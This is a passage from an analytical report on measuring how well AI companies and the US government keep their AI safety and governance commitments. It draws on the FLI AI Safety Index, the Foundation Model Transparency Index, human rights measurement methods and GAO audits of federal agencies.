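Some of the grading scales also combine several questions. To earn an A for information sharing, a company has to disclose a lot, cooperate with outside evaluators and support stronger regulation. A company that disclosed everything and lobbied against every safety bill would fit both the top and the bottom of the scale, so its grade would depend on which part each reviewer gave more weight. Two of the ten indicators in that domain are whether a company answered FLI's survey and whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe. A company that did neither would not have broken a promise unless it had committed to doing so.

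Averaging grades across domains lets good grades make up for bad ones. V-Dem limits this in its index of electoral democracy, which gives half the weight to a weighted average of five components and half to their product. If a country scores zero for clean elections, the product is zero and the country can't score above 0.375 out of 1, however well it does on the other four components. FLI's method has no such limit, so Anthropic's B+ for information sharing offsets its D+ for existential safety.

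FLI concedes that it can't verify what companies report and that poor disclosure is hard to distinguish from poor practice. When one reviewer objected that the current harms domain was not fully representative, FLI agreed that its benchmarks and documented incidents probably understate the harm, and said it would broaden the domain. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out to business customers that the scores don't certify how safely a model performs in use.

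The companies' public replies have been less specific. The Star's *AI companies' safety practices fail to meet global standards, study shows* (2025) includes replies about the December 2025 edition. Google DeepMind said it would keep innovating on safety as its models advanced, and OpenAI pointed to the frameworks and evaluations it shares. xAI sent what seemed to be an automated message, "Legacy media lies". Elon Musk, who founded xAI, was an early supporter of FLI, but xAI's failing grade shows no sign of favouritism.

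A sharper objection concerns Anthropic's first place. Krishan (2026), in *The "Safest" AI Company Is Reportedly Linked to a Strike*, points out that the company also faces questions about whether its technology helped the US military target a school in Minab, Iran, where a strike killed around 120 girls. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said he didn't know how the military had used the system, but that such a use wouldn't violate the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. If he is right about the red lines, the case wouldn't widen the gap between Anthropic's stated principles and its practice, even if the harm was grave. The panel did count the company's military work against it.

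Defenders of such ratings argue that imperfect scores are better than none. Yoshua Bengio, a Turing Award winner, said in the Future of Life Institute's announcement of the first edition that they help hold firms to their commitments and encourage competitors to improve. Zach Stein-Perlman, who compiled the AI Lab Watch scorecard on his own, wrote in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety* that he didn't "feel great about the numbers" and saw the site mostly as a collection of information. When a reader asked why it displayed so many numbers, he answered that they were much better than nothing.

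The evidence pack is probably the most valuable part of FLI's index for anyone measuring compliance. Stelling and colleagues contrast the index's breadth with the depth of their own scoring. FLI used SaferAI's indicators and evidence for its safety frameworks domain, so the two projects' similar rankings don't independently confirm each other.

### A survey built around promises

A survey to measure the compliance gap would ask about one promise at a time. Raters would see the promise's exact wording, the dates it was in force and a set of ordered answers. For a promise to test models before release, the question might be, "Between January and June 2026, how far did the company carry out the tests its framework required?"

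| Answer | Meaning |
| --- | --- |
| 0 | It released every model before starting the tests |
| 1 | It released at least one model, but not all, before starting the tests |
| 2 | It started the tests before every release but didn't always finish them |
| 3 | It finished the tests before every release, but sometimes too late to affect the decision |
| 4 | It always finished the tests in time to affect the decision |
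| Don't know | The rater has too little information |
| Not applicable | The framework required no tests in this period |

Choosing between 3 and 4 requires judgement from someone who knows how the company makes decisions. The other distinctions on the scale are closer to matters of fact, so two informed raters who disagree about them probably have different information. Each rater should therefore say whether their answer relies on direct involvement, internal documents, public documents or what others told them. The "don't know" option matters because, once ratings are averaged, readers can't tell a famous expert's forced guess from an informed answer.

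The raters should include current staff, former staff, outside testers who have worked with the company, and independent researchers. Insiders see more than outsiders but are less free to criticise. The organisers should choose whom to invite, since the company would probably pick people who view it favourably.

Employees take a risk by answering. According to FLI, only two of the nine companies, Anthropic and OpenAI, have published a whistleblowing policy, and its reviewers criticised Meta for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement. When OpenAI listed the groups its policy protects from retaliation in FLI's survey, it included current employees and contractors but not former employees. Former employees are among the best raters available, because they know the company and no longer depend on it for a salary.

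An independent host should run the survey, confirm that each person has worked at the company, and delete the link between names and answers. It could withhold staff results for any question answered by fewer than five people from a company, and paraphrase written comments that might reveal who wrote them. Even five may be too few if only six people at the company worked on the test. The organisers should ask each developer to state in writing that taking part doesn't breach its confidentiality agreements. A refusal would be worth publishing, though a company may have legitimate secrets to protect.

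All the raters, internal and external, would then grade the same hypothetical cases. In one, a developer might promise to finish eight tests before releasing a model, but finish only seven and complete the eighth four days after release, finding no problem. A second case could be identical except that the eighth test reveals a serious danger. The developer broke its promise in the same way in both cases, so raters who grade them differently are judging the outcome as well as whether the promise was kept.

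Test cases can't detect every bias, because a rater may judge an invented company fairly and still give a former employer the benefit of the doubt.

### Too few experts, with too many ties

V-Dem can recruit separate experts for each country, but few people know how a particular AI developer runs its safety tests. An evaluator who wants five ratings for each of 12 developers needs 60 ratings in total. If each expert can competently rate four developers, 15 experts are enough, but each expert would then supply a fifth of the ratings for each of four developers.

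Such a small group also makes the full item response model hard to use. A scale with five answers has four cut-points, so fitting the model means estimating those four plus σ for each rater. Four ratings per expert aren't enough for that without strong assumptions about how raters behave. Adding eight test cases would help by giving twelve ratings per expert, but the estimates would still be rough. Publishing every anonymous answer alongside the median would be safer than publishing a precise-looking score.

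Many of the people who know enough to rate a company's compliance also have ties to it. They may have worked there, hold shares, receive research funding or free access to models, or hope for a job. Others work for a competitor or campaign against the company. FLI tried to limit such conflicts by drawing its first panel mainly from universities. Its survey now asks each company about its outside testers' financial and governance ties to the company and their commercial dependence on it. Raters could answer the same questions about themselves and disclose any public position they have taken on the company.

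People with shares in a company, or in its direct competitors, shouldn't rate it. People with other ties should be included, because excluding them would remove most of the raters with inside knowledge, but the results should be published both with and without their answers. If five raters answer the question about testing with 4, 4, 3, 1 and 1, and the three highest answers come from people with ties to the company, the average is 2.6 with those answers and 1 without them.

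The difference could reflect bias or better information. The higher answers deserve more weight if the three experts who gave them saw the test records and the other two relied on news reports, but they add little if the three had only heard from colleagues that everything was fine. An auditor who can inspect the test records would settle the question more reliably than a larger panel.

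## How scores can mislead

An expert panel that rates the same companies every year may slowly become stricter. If it does, a company's score can stay flat or fall while its conduct improves. Human rights researchers have argued about this problem for more than a decade. Their most common scales of government repression show almost no change in the world average from the late 1970s to 2010, despite the spread of democracy and human rights norms.

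### When monitors become stricter

Fariss (2014), in *Respect for Human Rights has Improved Over Time*, argues that governments' respect for human rights improved even though average scores stayed flat. Researchers take most of their data on torture, killings, disappearances and political imprisonment from annual reports by Amnesty International and the US State Department. Fariss argues that over the years these monitors looked harder for abuse, looked in more places and counted more acts as abuse.

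The State Department's report on Guatemala had 329 words about torture in 1981 and 3,669 in 2001. Coders recorded frequent torture there in 1981, less in 1991 and frequent torture again in 2001. The longer report could explain some of the recorded increase after 1991. Amnesty International at first concentrated on political prisoners and did not document Guatemala's disappearances until 1976, although they had been common for years. In 1999, the European Court of Human Rights ruled that acts it had once classed as inhuman and degrading treatment might count as torture in future.

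This can hide an improvement. Suppose a monitor sorts countries into three groups by their true respect for rights, where higher is better.

| Year | "Frequent" torture | "Some" torture | "No" torture | Country's true level | Its label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1981 | Below −1 | −1 to 1 | Above 1 | −0.5 | Some |
| 2001 | Below 0 | 0 to 2 | Above 2 | 0.5 | Some |

The country improved by a full point but kept the same label. A country that stayed at −0.5 would have dropped to "frequent" even though its use of torture had not increased.

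To correct for this, Fariss used an item response model, the kind V-Dem uses for its experts, but let some of the cut-points move from year to year. He combined 13 indicators covering 1949 to 2010. Eight of them come from the monitors' reports, which nobody revises later. The other five record whether extreme events such as genocide or political executions took place, and most of their compilers update old entries when new evidence appears. The probability that country i gets grade k on indicator j in year t is

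F(α_tjk − β_jθ_it) − F(α_tj(k−1) − β_jθ_it)

Here θ is the country's true respect for rights, β is how closely the indicator follows it, α stands for the cut-points, and F is the cumulative distribution of the errors. Fariss removed the t from the cut-points for the five event indicators, so a genocide counts the same in 1950 as in 2010.

In this model, average respect for rights worsened until the late 1970s and then improved. The model fits the data better than one in which all the cut-points stay fixed. On a measure of fit that penalises complexity, where lower is better and a difference of ten is substantial, it scored 53,706 and the fixed model scored 55,027. The cut-points for political imprisonment didn't change over time, which makes sense because Amnesty had monitored it from the beginning.

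The correction also reversed the finding on the UN Convention against Torture. With fixed cut-points, countries that had ratified the convention had worse records than others, much as studies by Hathaway and by Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui had found. Their records were better than others' when the cut-points were allowed to move. More countries ratified as the monitors became stricter, so the older data made ratification look harmful. The two estimates clearly differ (p < 0.004), but the new one is only weakly distinguishable from zero (p < 0.098). It also doesn't prove that the treaty helped, since governments that respect rights may be more willing to ratify. Fariss (2017), in *The Changing Standard of Accountability*, reported a positive association between ratification and respect for rights across UN human rights treaties more generally.

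Cingranelli and Filippov (2018), in *Are Human Rights Practices Improving?*, objected that the upward trend came almost entirely from rare mass killings. They replaced all the data on lesser abuses, including torture, with random numbers and got an identical trend. When they changed the model so that every indicator could have a similar effect, the improvement disappeared. Fariss (2019), in *Yes, Human Rights Practices Are Improving Over Time*, replied that they had misunderstood the changing standard, which concerns how monitors write their reports rather than how academics code them. He added that simulations and further models supported his conclusion.

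The result with random numbers is less surprising than it sounds, because if the cut-points for the reports can move every year, a year of worse ratings could mean either more abuse or stricter monitors. The reports still help to compare countries within a year, but the event data are the main way to distinguish more abuse from stricter monitoring over time. Fariss's trend therefore depends on the assumption that mass killing and torture rise and fall together. If governments stopped committing massacres but tortured as much as before, his model would overstate the improvement. The flat trend depends on the assumption that monitors were no stricter in 2010 than in 1980, which is hard to believe given the Guatemala figures. Fariss is probably right that the standard changed, but the size of the improvement is doubtful, especially for torture.

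For AI developers, the closest equivalent to event data is a record of simple facts, such as whether a company published a model card by the day of release, because a missing model card means the same thing every year. Where an evaluator needs a panel's judgement, this year's panel can also grade last year's evidence without seeing the old grades. If last year's panel gave a company a C+ and this year's gives the same evidence a C, the standard has become stricter by a third of a letter grade, and a fall of that size in the company's new grade is not evidence of a change in its conduct.

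### Why a transparency index rose and then fell

A score can also change because the evaluator changes the questions or the companies. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, run by researchers at Stanford, Princeton and other universities, gives AI developers one point for each of 100 kinds of information they disclose, mostly about their flagship model, so it measures openness rather than compliance. Its average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, then fell to about 41 in 2025.

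Most of the rise was real, but the researchers helped to cause it. In 2023 they searched for public information themselves. For *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues (2024) kept the same 100 indicators but asked the companies to submit reports, which could include information they had never published. This new information added 14.2 points to the average.

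Some of the gains meant less than others. The average score for disclosures about data workers, the people who label and write training data, rose from 17% to 50%, largely because three developers stated that they used no outside data workers. Without those three, the later average was 36%. This is close to vacuous fulfilment, although stating that they use no outside workers does give the public some information.

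*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023) had announced that later editions would adjust the indicators. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) introduced 55 new indicators, revised 36 and kept nine unchanged. Five of the 14 developers from 2024 also left the index, and four others joined. The published scores can be used to separate the effect of this change in companies from the rest of the fall in scores.

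| Step | Average | Change |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All 14 developers in 2024 | 57.9 | |
| Leave out the five that dropped out | 55.3 | −2.6 |
| Move the remaining nine to their 2025 scores | 49.2 | −6.1 |
| Add the four newcomers | 40.7 | −8.5 |

Nearly two-thirds of the 17.2-point fall therefore comes from the change in which companies were scored. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), Stanford CRFM's summary of the results, lists the newcomers' scores as 32 for DeepSeek, 26 for Alibaba and 14 each for xAI and Midjourney. The index had never covered these four companies before, so their scores can't show a decline.

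The other 6.1 points reflect a mix of new indicators, new ways of gathering evidence and real decline. All nine developers wrote their own reports in 2024, but in 2025 the researchers had to write those for Anthropic and Mistral. Those two accounted for 42 points of the nine developers' net loss of 55. The average for the seven that wrote their own reports both times fell slightly, from 56.0 in 2024 to 54.1 in 2025, but some of their individual scores changed much more. IBM gained 31 points and Writer gained 16, while Meta lost 29 and OpenAI lost 14.

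Even a change in one company's score can be hard to interpret. Mistral fell from 55 in 2024 to 18 in 2025, but its flagship also changed from a model that anyone could download to a closed one. The company did become less open about its flagship, but that is different from withholding facts it used to publish about the same kind of product.

We can't tell how much of the 6.1 points is due to the new indicators, because some changes made points harder to earn and others made them easier. A developer used to get credit for almost any clear description of what its model could do, but now has to list the capabilities it specifically trained for in the later stages of development. However, a developer that doesn't know how much energy its training used can now earn the point by saying so and naming the supplier that knows.

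Some of the decline in transparency is real. Wan and colleagues found that OpenAI named Microsoft Azure as its provider of computing power in 2024 but named no provider in 2025. AI21 Labs stopped disclosing the size of its training data and its carbon emissions. Meta gave the number of chips used for its earlier model, but only the chip type and total hours of use for Llama 4. These examples support the claim that several major developers became more secretive, but not that the industry became 17 points less transparent.

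Statisticians who change the basket of goods in a price index usually price both baskets for a while, and an evaluator can do the same with indicators. For a fixed group of companies, scoring the 2025 evidence against the old list as well as the new one splits the change into two parts:

effect of the new list = 2025 score on the new list − 2025 score on the old list

change in disclosure = 2025 score on the old list − 2024 score on the old list

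For example, if the nine developers would have averaged 52 on the old list in 2025, the new list would account for 2.8 points of their fall and the change in disclosure for 3.3. Separating the two effects requires scoring developers on both lists for one year, a modest effort for a trend that people can trust.

### How openness affects a score

Even with a fixed standard and list of questions, evaluators know more about some companies than about others. Fariss writes that Ann Marie Clark and Kathryn Sikkink coined the term "human rights information paradox" in 2013 for a similar problem. Campaigners who uncover abuses can make the world look worse because more of the abuse is on record. Critics of the idea include David Richards, who published *The Myth of Information Effects in Human Rights Data* in 2016.

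The same effect can distort a comparison between two companies in a single year, because the number of recorded breaches is the true number multiplied by the share that outsiders discover.

| | Breaches | Share discovered | Breaches on record |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open developer | 4 | 75% | 3 |
| Secretive developer | 10 | 20% | 2 |

An evaluator who scored developers by counting their known breaches would favor a developer that hides its breaches over one that discloses them. Anthropic risked a worse score on such a count when it disclosed the eleven-month gap in its classifier.

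Companies already tend to publish the test results that flatter them. Wan and colleagues report that 12 of the 13 developers disclosed tests of what their models could do, but only four published the results of risk tests when they released the model. The researchers suggest that capability results help sell a model, while risk results may lead to lawsuits.

The error is reversed when an evaluator gives points for documents. By the end of 2024, most of the White House signatories had published nothing about how they protected model weights. In the 2025 transparency index, eight of 13 developers earned the point for disclosing this, partly because the index had prompted new disclosures. The companies and criteria differ between the two, but some developers had probably been protecting their weights already, so the new points don't necessarily reflect better security.

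xAI shows how a company with a good document can follow it badly. Stelling and colleagues gave its framework 31% for risk modelling, the second-highest of the twelve companies, because it was one of only two that set out concrete ways in which a catastrophe might happen. Yet this was the company that released Grok 4 without the model card it had promised.

Transparency indexes also give the same score, zero, to an open refusal and to silence. Anthropic stated that the information for 27 of the 100 indicators was proprietary. Google admitted withholding information on 30 and sometimes gave specific reasons, such as the risk that competitors could work out its methods from the amount of computing power it used. A zero is right for an index of disclosure, but someone measuring compliance should record the refusal and the reason separately, because the reason can be checked against what similar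 companies disclose.

Evaluators can reduce these errors by recording how each breach became known and listing separately the ones that companies admitted themselves. They can also estimate how many breaches they have missed by comparing two searches. Suppose an auditor finds six breaches, journalists find five, and three appear on both lists. The journalists found half of the auditor's six. If they also found half of all breaches, the total is ten. The two lists contain eight different breaches, so about two remain hidden.

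This method assumes that the searches are independent and that every breach is equally easy to find. If the journalists had read the auditor's report, they would find more of the same breaches, and the estimate would be too low. The estimate is also very rough with so few cases. Still, a second search is often worthwhile. When Wan and colleagues had both people and an AI agent search for information on six developers, the agent found something the people had missed on an average of 13 indicators per company, while the people did better on eight. Some of what the agent found was irrelevant, so experts still had to check it.

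### Two companies in four indices

Different indices can also rank the same two companies in opposite order. The table compares Meta with Google or Google's AI laboratory, Google DeepMind. The AI Lab Watch figures are the ones Stelling and colleagues quote.

| Index | What it mainly rates | Meta | Google or Google DeepMind |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SaferAI | The text of safety frameworks | 21% | 20% |
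| AI Lab Watch | Safety practices in general | 5% | 20% |
| AI Safety Index, July 2026 | Responsible conduct, as judged by a panel | 1.32 out of 4.3 | 2.01 out of 4.3 |
| Foundation Model Transparency Index, 2025 | Public disclosure | 31 out of 100 | 41 out of 100 |

Investors face a similar problem with ratings of how sustainable companies are. In a 2022 study, Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon divided the disagreement between raters into three parts. Raters may cover different things (scope), assess the same thing differently (measurement), or disagree about how much each thing matters (weight).

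Much of the disagreement about Meta comes from differences in what the raters assessed. SaferAI read only the companies' frameworks, while the other raters also considered things like safety research and model cards. A company can write a decent framework and do little safety research, or the reverse.

Weights can change the ranking when scores are as close as SaferAI's. SaferAI weights its four areas equally. Meta scores higher than Google DeepMind in three of them, but Google DeepMind leads by 27% to 20% in risk treatment, which covers safeguards. If risk treatment counted double, Google DeepMind would move ahead overall, by 21.8% to 21.0%. But no reweighting of the four areas could lower Meta's score to the 5% that AI Lab Watch gave it, because Meta's lowest area score is 15%. The rest of that difference has to come from scope, measurement or the weights within each area.

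The effect of measurement is harder to isolate, but the AI Safety Index may show it. Its panel used SaferAI's evidence on safety frameworks but reversed the order of the two companies, giving Google DeepMind a C and Meta a C-. Stelling and colleagues had marked Google DeepMind down for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary" and given Meta credit for its threat scenarios and its plans for monitoring models after release. The panel may have cared less about wording. But it also graded later, when the frameworks may have changed, and its members could choose their own weights, so measurement probably doesn't explain the whole difference.

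A gap of one percentage point is too small to mean much. It is reasonable to conclude that Meta and Google DeepMind had frameworks of similar quality, and that Google DeepMind did better on the wider range of practices that other raters examined. These findings are compatible, but averaging the four indices would hide them by mixing the quality of a text with openness and conduct.

### Raising a score without changing conduct

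Once an index matters to companies, they have a reason to look for easy points. Wan and colleagues found that all five Frontier Model Forum members they scored landed in the middle of their ranking. They suggest that large developers want to avoid the bottom but gain little from reaching the top. A company with that aim would naturally start with the points that require the least change.

A company can raise its score with little effort by writing answers that fit the scoring guide. In 2025 the transparency team gave companies sample answers for the first time, and almost all of IBM's disclosures copied their format. IBM scored 95, the highest score in the history of the index. Copying the format was not a sign of bad faith, since IBM also revealed things that most companies hide, including an estimated cost of $10 million for one of its models. Writing to the guide is a bigger problem for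 a measure of compliance than for an index of disclosure, which is meant to get companies to publish more. A company can describe an excellent whistleblowing policy in the approved format while its managers ignore it.

Companies can also gain points by contesting their initial scores. After seeing those scores, developers in the 2025 index corrected or added to their answers on an average of 19 indicators, and the average score rose by 9.7 points. AI21 Labs gained 19 points. Many of the corrections were probably right, but companies with staff to spare for this work have an advantage.

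Developers that took part by writing their own reports averaged 54 points, compared with 25 for those whose reports the researchers wrote. Wan and colleagues then looked at six indicators that a developer can satisfy only with something public, such as downloadable weights or a log of changes. On those, developers that took part averaged 4.6 out of six, and the others averaged 3.5. The developers that took part do seem to be more open in general, but much of their lead probably came from writing their own reports.

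Developers also chose which flagship model they would be judged on, in consultation with the transparency team, and it is easier to be open about a small model than an expensive one. Companies can refuse to take part, too. In 2024, 14 of the 19 developers the team approached agreed to submit reports, but in 2025 only seven of 23 did. The team rightly scored six of the others anyway, but the remaining ten, including Microsoft, Apple and Nvidia, got no score.

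A developer can raise its compliance score by making promises that are easy to keep. If it keeps six of its ten promises, it scores 60%. If it then adds ten trivial promises and keeps them all, its score rises to 16/20, or 80%, although it still breaks the same four. Weighting promises by importance limits this problem, as does publishing the broken promises next to the score.

Ties between raters and companies can also bias scores. The Stanford centre that hosts the transparency index has partnerships with Google and IBM, and one of the project's leading researchers took a job at Google in October 2025, after the team had settled the scores. The team disclosed all this and states that the partnerships did not affect its work. It also published the companies' answers and its reasons for each score, so outsiders can check for favouritism.

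The best defence against writing to the scoring guide is to keep part of the test secret. An evaluator can do this by not revealing which of a developer's promises it will investigate in depth. Hidden questions about practices the developer never promised would be unfair in a measure of compliance. Suppose a developer has made 40 promises and the evaluator picks eight at random. If the developer is breaking ten of them, the sample has a 92% chance of including at least one broken promise. If it is breaking only two, the chance is 36%, so random checks are much better at exposing general neglect than at finding a single serious breach. The evaluator should always check the few promises that matter most and use the random sample for the rest.

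A disclosure index can include a core of questions that stay the same, so that scores can be compared over time, and a hidden set that changes every year. A company that does far better on the core questions than on hidden ones of similar difficulty has probably prepared specifically for the core questions.

Evaluators can also compare scores with outcomes, such as how released models behave in outside tests or how often they cause harm. A company can't improve these outcomes by rewriting a policy, but it can train a model to do well on a test it knows about, and incident counts rise with the number of users. Evaluators therefore need to keep the tests secret and adjust incident counts for the number of users. Outcome data are most useful as a warning that the scores may be misleading. If the companies with the best scores have no better outcomes over several years, either the scores are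 wrong or the practices that raise them don't help.

Audits are the most direct check on a score, because an auditor can examine the same promises with better evidence. Suppose an index based on public documents scores a developer as keeping nine of ten promises, but an auditor with inside access confirms only six. The index has overstated that developer's record by 30 percentage points, and it has probably overstated the records of other developers it scored the same way. The error for those developers could well be larger, since a company that expects bad results is less likely to let an auditor in.

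## Measuring governments against their own AI commitments

A government's compliance gap is easier to measure than a company's in one respect, because auditors have more access to records. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, has a legal right to most federal agencies' records, while an AI developer can turn an auditor away.

Governments are harder to measure in other respects. They make promises to each other, usually in broad declarations, and to their own citizens, often in laws and orders that name an office and a deadline. They also promise both to control what companies do with AI and to take care with the AI systems they use themselves, such as those that screen travellers or assess benefit claims. A country can have strict rules for companies and careless agencies, so it needs separate scores as a regulator and as a user.

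A new government can also revoke its predecessor's commitments. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave agencies many tasks, and President Trump revoked it in January 2025. After that, an agency that dropped an unfinished task broke no commitment still in force, unless Congress had also written the task into law.

Weak capacity can also look like bad faith. An agency may publish nothing because it is ignoring an order or because nobody on its staff understands the order.

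### What governments have promised each other

The OECD principles, UNESCO's Recommendation and the G7's Hiroshima process are among the best-known international statements on AI. The G7, a group of seven rich democracies plus the EU, began the Hiroshima process in 2023. The main result of the process is a code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI.

| Promise | Who should act | Follow-up | Who supplies the evidence |
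| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OECD AI Principles | Governments, and anyone who builds or uses AI | The OECD publishes a database of national policies and occasional progress reports | Mostly governments |
| UNESCO's Recommendation on the Ethics of AI | Mostly governments | Member states report periodically, and some agree to a readiness assessment | Governments, and national experts working with UNESCO |
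| G7 Hiroshima process | Mostly companies | Companies answer a questionnaire, and the OECD publishes the answers | The companies |

The OECD and Hiroshima follow-ups depend almost entirely on self-reporting. UNESCO's readiness assessments use outside experts but need the government's cooperation. They cover a country's laws, institutions, skills, economy and infrastructure, so they mainly show whether the country is equipped to follow the Recommendation, not whether it does.

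None of the three produces a ruling that a particular government has broken its commitments. The Hiroshima questionnaire does not cover governments, so a G7 member has a compliance gap under that process only if it fails to do something the governments themselves committed to, such as setting up a way to monitor the code.

### Following one promise from law to experience

The UN human rights office sorts indicators into three kinds. *Structural* indicators record whether a state has adopted the relevant laws and policies. *Process* indicators record the steps officials take to carry them out, and *outcome* indicators record what people experience.

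The OECD principles include a version of the promise that people can contest an automated decision, and some countries have made it law. Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government* (2026) describes France's Digital Republic Act of 2016, which lets people appeal automated administrative decisions to a human reviewer and requires the government to tell them when it has used automation.

| Kind of indicator | Question | Evidence |
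| --- | --- | --- |
| Structure | Does the law let people appeal to a human? | The text of the law |
| Process | Does each automated system have an appeal route with trained staff? | Agency records, staffing and waiting times |
| Outcome | What share of wrong decisions does someone correct? | An independent recheck of a random sample of decisions |

In the United States, a 2025 memo from the White House's Office of Management and Budget requires federal agencies to apply minimum safeguards, including a consistent way to appeal, to "high-impact" AI, meaning AI that could significantly affect the public. Agencies had until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop using the systems. FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the State Department's inventory had no information about an established appeal process for either of its two remaining high-impact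 uses, so outsiders couldn't confirm that one existed.

Outcomes are the hardest to measure. Suppose a benefits agency's software wrongly refuses 1,000 claims in a year. Of those claimants, 300 appeal and 240 win. The agency could truthfully say that 80% of justified appeals succeed, but it has corrected only 24% of the wrong refusals.

The other 700 mistakes would not appear in appeal records. If independent reviewers rechecked a random sample of 500 refusals and found 50 wrong, they could estimate the total number of mistaken refusals at about 1,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 740 to 1,260.

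Whether the agency has broken its promise depends on how the promise was worded. If the government promised only a right to appeal, it may have kept its word even though three-quarters of the people wrongly refused benefits never got their money. The gap would then be between the means it promised and the end they were meant to serve. If it promised that nobody would lose benefits because of a software error, the same figures would show that it broke its promise.

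### Forty-five requirements for the US government

The strongest direct study of a government's AI promises looked at legal requirements that the United States had set for itself. In *The Bureaucratic Challenge to AI Governance*, Lawrence, Cui and Ho (2023) listed every action that a federal body "shall" take under two executive orders and one act of Congress. They found 45 that were already due or had no deadline. For each, they recorded which body was responsible, what it had to produce and by when.

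They then searched for public evidence in October and November 2022. They counted a requirement as implemented even if the agency finished late, and gave agencies the benefit of the doubt when the evidence was ambiguous.

| Source of the requirements | Total | Verified as implemented | Unknown | Not implemented |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AI Leadership Order (2019) | 23 | 9 | 13 | 1 |
| Trustworthy AI Order (2020) | 16 | 2 | 12 | 2 |
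| AI in Government Act (2020) | 6 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| All three | 45 | 12 | 26 | 7 |

These counts come from the study's detailed tables. Its main text gives 11 implemented requirements but also an implementation rate of 27%, which corresponds to 12. One summary table swaps the "implemented" and "not implemented" headings, so a reader relying on it would think the government had verifiably done only 16% of what it had to do.

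The government met between 27% and 84% of the 45 requirements. The range is wide because outsiders could not tell whether 26 of them had been met. Many of those 26 were open-ended duties, such as to "consider" or "pursue" something, which left no document for outsiders to find. The act of Congress had the worst record. Agencies met none of its four deadlines, including one for guidance on buying and using AI.

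Lawrence and colleagues also examined two documents that agencies had to publish. The first was a plan for regulating AI. There was no public list of the agencies that had to write one, so the researchers identified 41 that probably did. They looked for each plan at the web address the government had specified, through a general web search, on the agency's own site and in the library at AI.gov, and found five. A yes-or-no indicator of publication would score the Department of Energy, which wrote "None" in every section of its plan, the same as the Department of Health and Human Services, which listed 11 relevant statutes and four planned regulatory actions.

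The second document was an inventory of the agency's own uses of AI. The share of agencies without an inventory depends heavily on which agencies are counted.

| Agencies and sub-agencies | Number | Share without an inventory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All that the order might cover | 220 | 76% |
| Those with more than 400 employees | 125 | 62% |
| Those known to use AI | 49 | 47% |

The 47% figure is the best measure of non-compliance, because an agency that doesn't use AI has nothing to list. But it probably isn't typical of all agencies that use AI. An earlier survey identified the 49 agencies from their activities up to 2019, and early adopters may keep better records of their AI use.

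Some inventories were clearly incomplete. Customs and Border Protection runs a facial recognition system for travellers and had published a website and many privacy documents about it, but the system was missing from its parent department's inventory. The omission more likely happened because the people who compiled the inventory didn't talk to the people who ran the system than because anyone wanted to keep it secret.

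Lawrence and colleagues mainly blame agencies' weak capacity, made worse by vague instructions. Agencies lacked technical staff and committed leaders, and by one estimate fewer than 2% of new machine learning PhDs went into government in 2020. Lawrence and colleagues don't rule out other explanations, such as that agencies expected the Trustworthy AI Order not to last because President Trump issued it after losing the 2020 election.

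The study may also have changed the agency behavior it was measuring, since at least eight agencies posted an inventory or an explanation after the first version appeared in December 2022. Lawrence and colleagues welcomed this but warned that a document posted to meet a tracker's criteria is poor evidence that an agency is ready to use AI responsibly.

### What later reviews found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) covered 23 large civilian agencies and drew on interviews with officials as well as public documents. One agency was exempt from the AI requirements. Of the other 22, ten (45%) had met all the requirements specific to them and 12 had met some. Twenty agencies had reported about 1,200 current or planned uses of AI, but only five had given complete information about each use. Two inventories included systems that the agencies later decided weren't AI.

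Rules that followed Biden's order required agencies to publish either a plan for complying or a statement that they didn't use AI. *Assessing the Implementation of Federal AI Leadership and Compliance Mandates* (Wang, Suzgun and colleagues, 2025) found that 30 of 35 large agencies (86%) had done so by October 2024, compared with 12% for the earlier plans on regulating AI.

That comparison exaggerates the improvement, because the earlier figure included small regulators and the documents had different purposes. But much of the improvement is real, since only five of the government's 24 biggest agencies published the earlier plan and all 24 published the later one. Only 22 of the 35 met the deadline, however.

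Fewer plans covered the steps closest to practice. Of the 42 agencies of all sizes that filed a plan, 25 said they were developing guidance on generative AI, 14 said they were setting up safeguards, and 9 explained how the safeguards worked.

The Trump administration replaced those rules with OMB's memo in April 2025 but kept many of the safeguards. As of July 2025, GAO counted 94 government-wide federal requirements on AI. FedScoop's survey of 28 agencies after the April 2026 deadline is the most detailed public account of whether agencies complied. The Department of Veterans Affairs had filled in all nine compliance fields for its 90 deployed high-impact uses. The departments of Justice, Commerce, Transportation, Homeland Security, and Health and Human Services had posted no updated inventory and didn't reply. NASA said that its one high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory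 listed the independent review as incomplete.

Other agencies exempted AI uses from the safeguards by relabelling them as not high-impact. The Environmental Protection Agency did this for a records system, and the Department of Energy did it for two uses at one laboratory, including Microsoft's office assistant Copilot. Both decisions may be right, since an office assistant, for example, hardly seems high-impact. But relabelling a system raises an agency's share of promises kept without any change in safety, just as deleting a broken promise does for a company. An evaluator should list relabelled systems separately and check the reasons for each change.

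GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that the Small Business Administration had not consistently reported its uses of AI. According to MeriTalk's *SBA Falls Short on Mandated AI Disclosure, GAO Warns*, the agency published no inventory from 2021 to 2024 and posted its first, which listed seven uses, in March 2026. Lawrence and colleagues had listed it among the agencies that posted an inventory or an explanation after their study. Both accounts can be right if the agency posted only an explanation, and evaluators might differ on whether to accept that.

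The inventories have grown quickly. ExecutiveGov's *Federal AI Use Cases Surge Past 3,600 as Agencies Scale Adoption* reports 3,611 uses at 56 agencies for 2025, more than double the year before. Brookings' *Assessing the State of AI Adoption Across the Federal Government* counts 41 reporting agencies, up from 21 in 2023. The growth could reflect more use of AI or more honest reporting. Valerie Wirtschafter, who did the Brookings analysis, told FedScoop that the cause was "probably both", and also cited NASA, whose own list had grown enormously.

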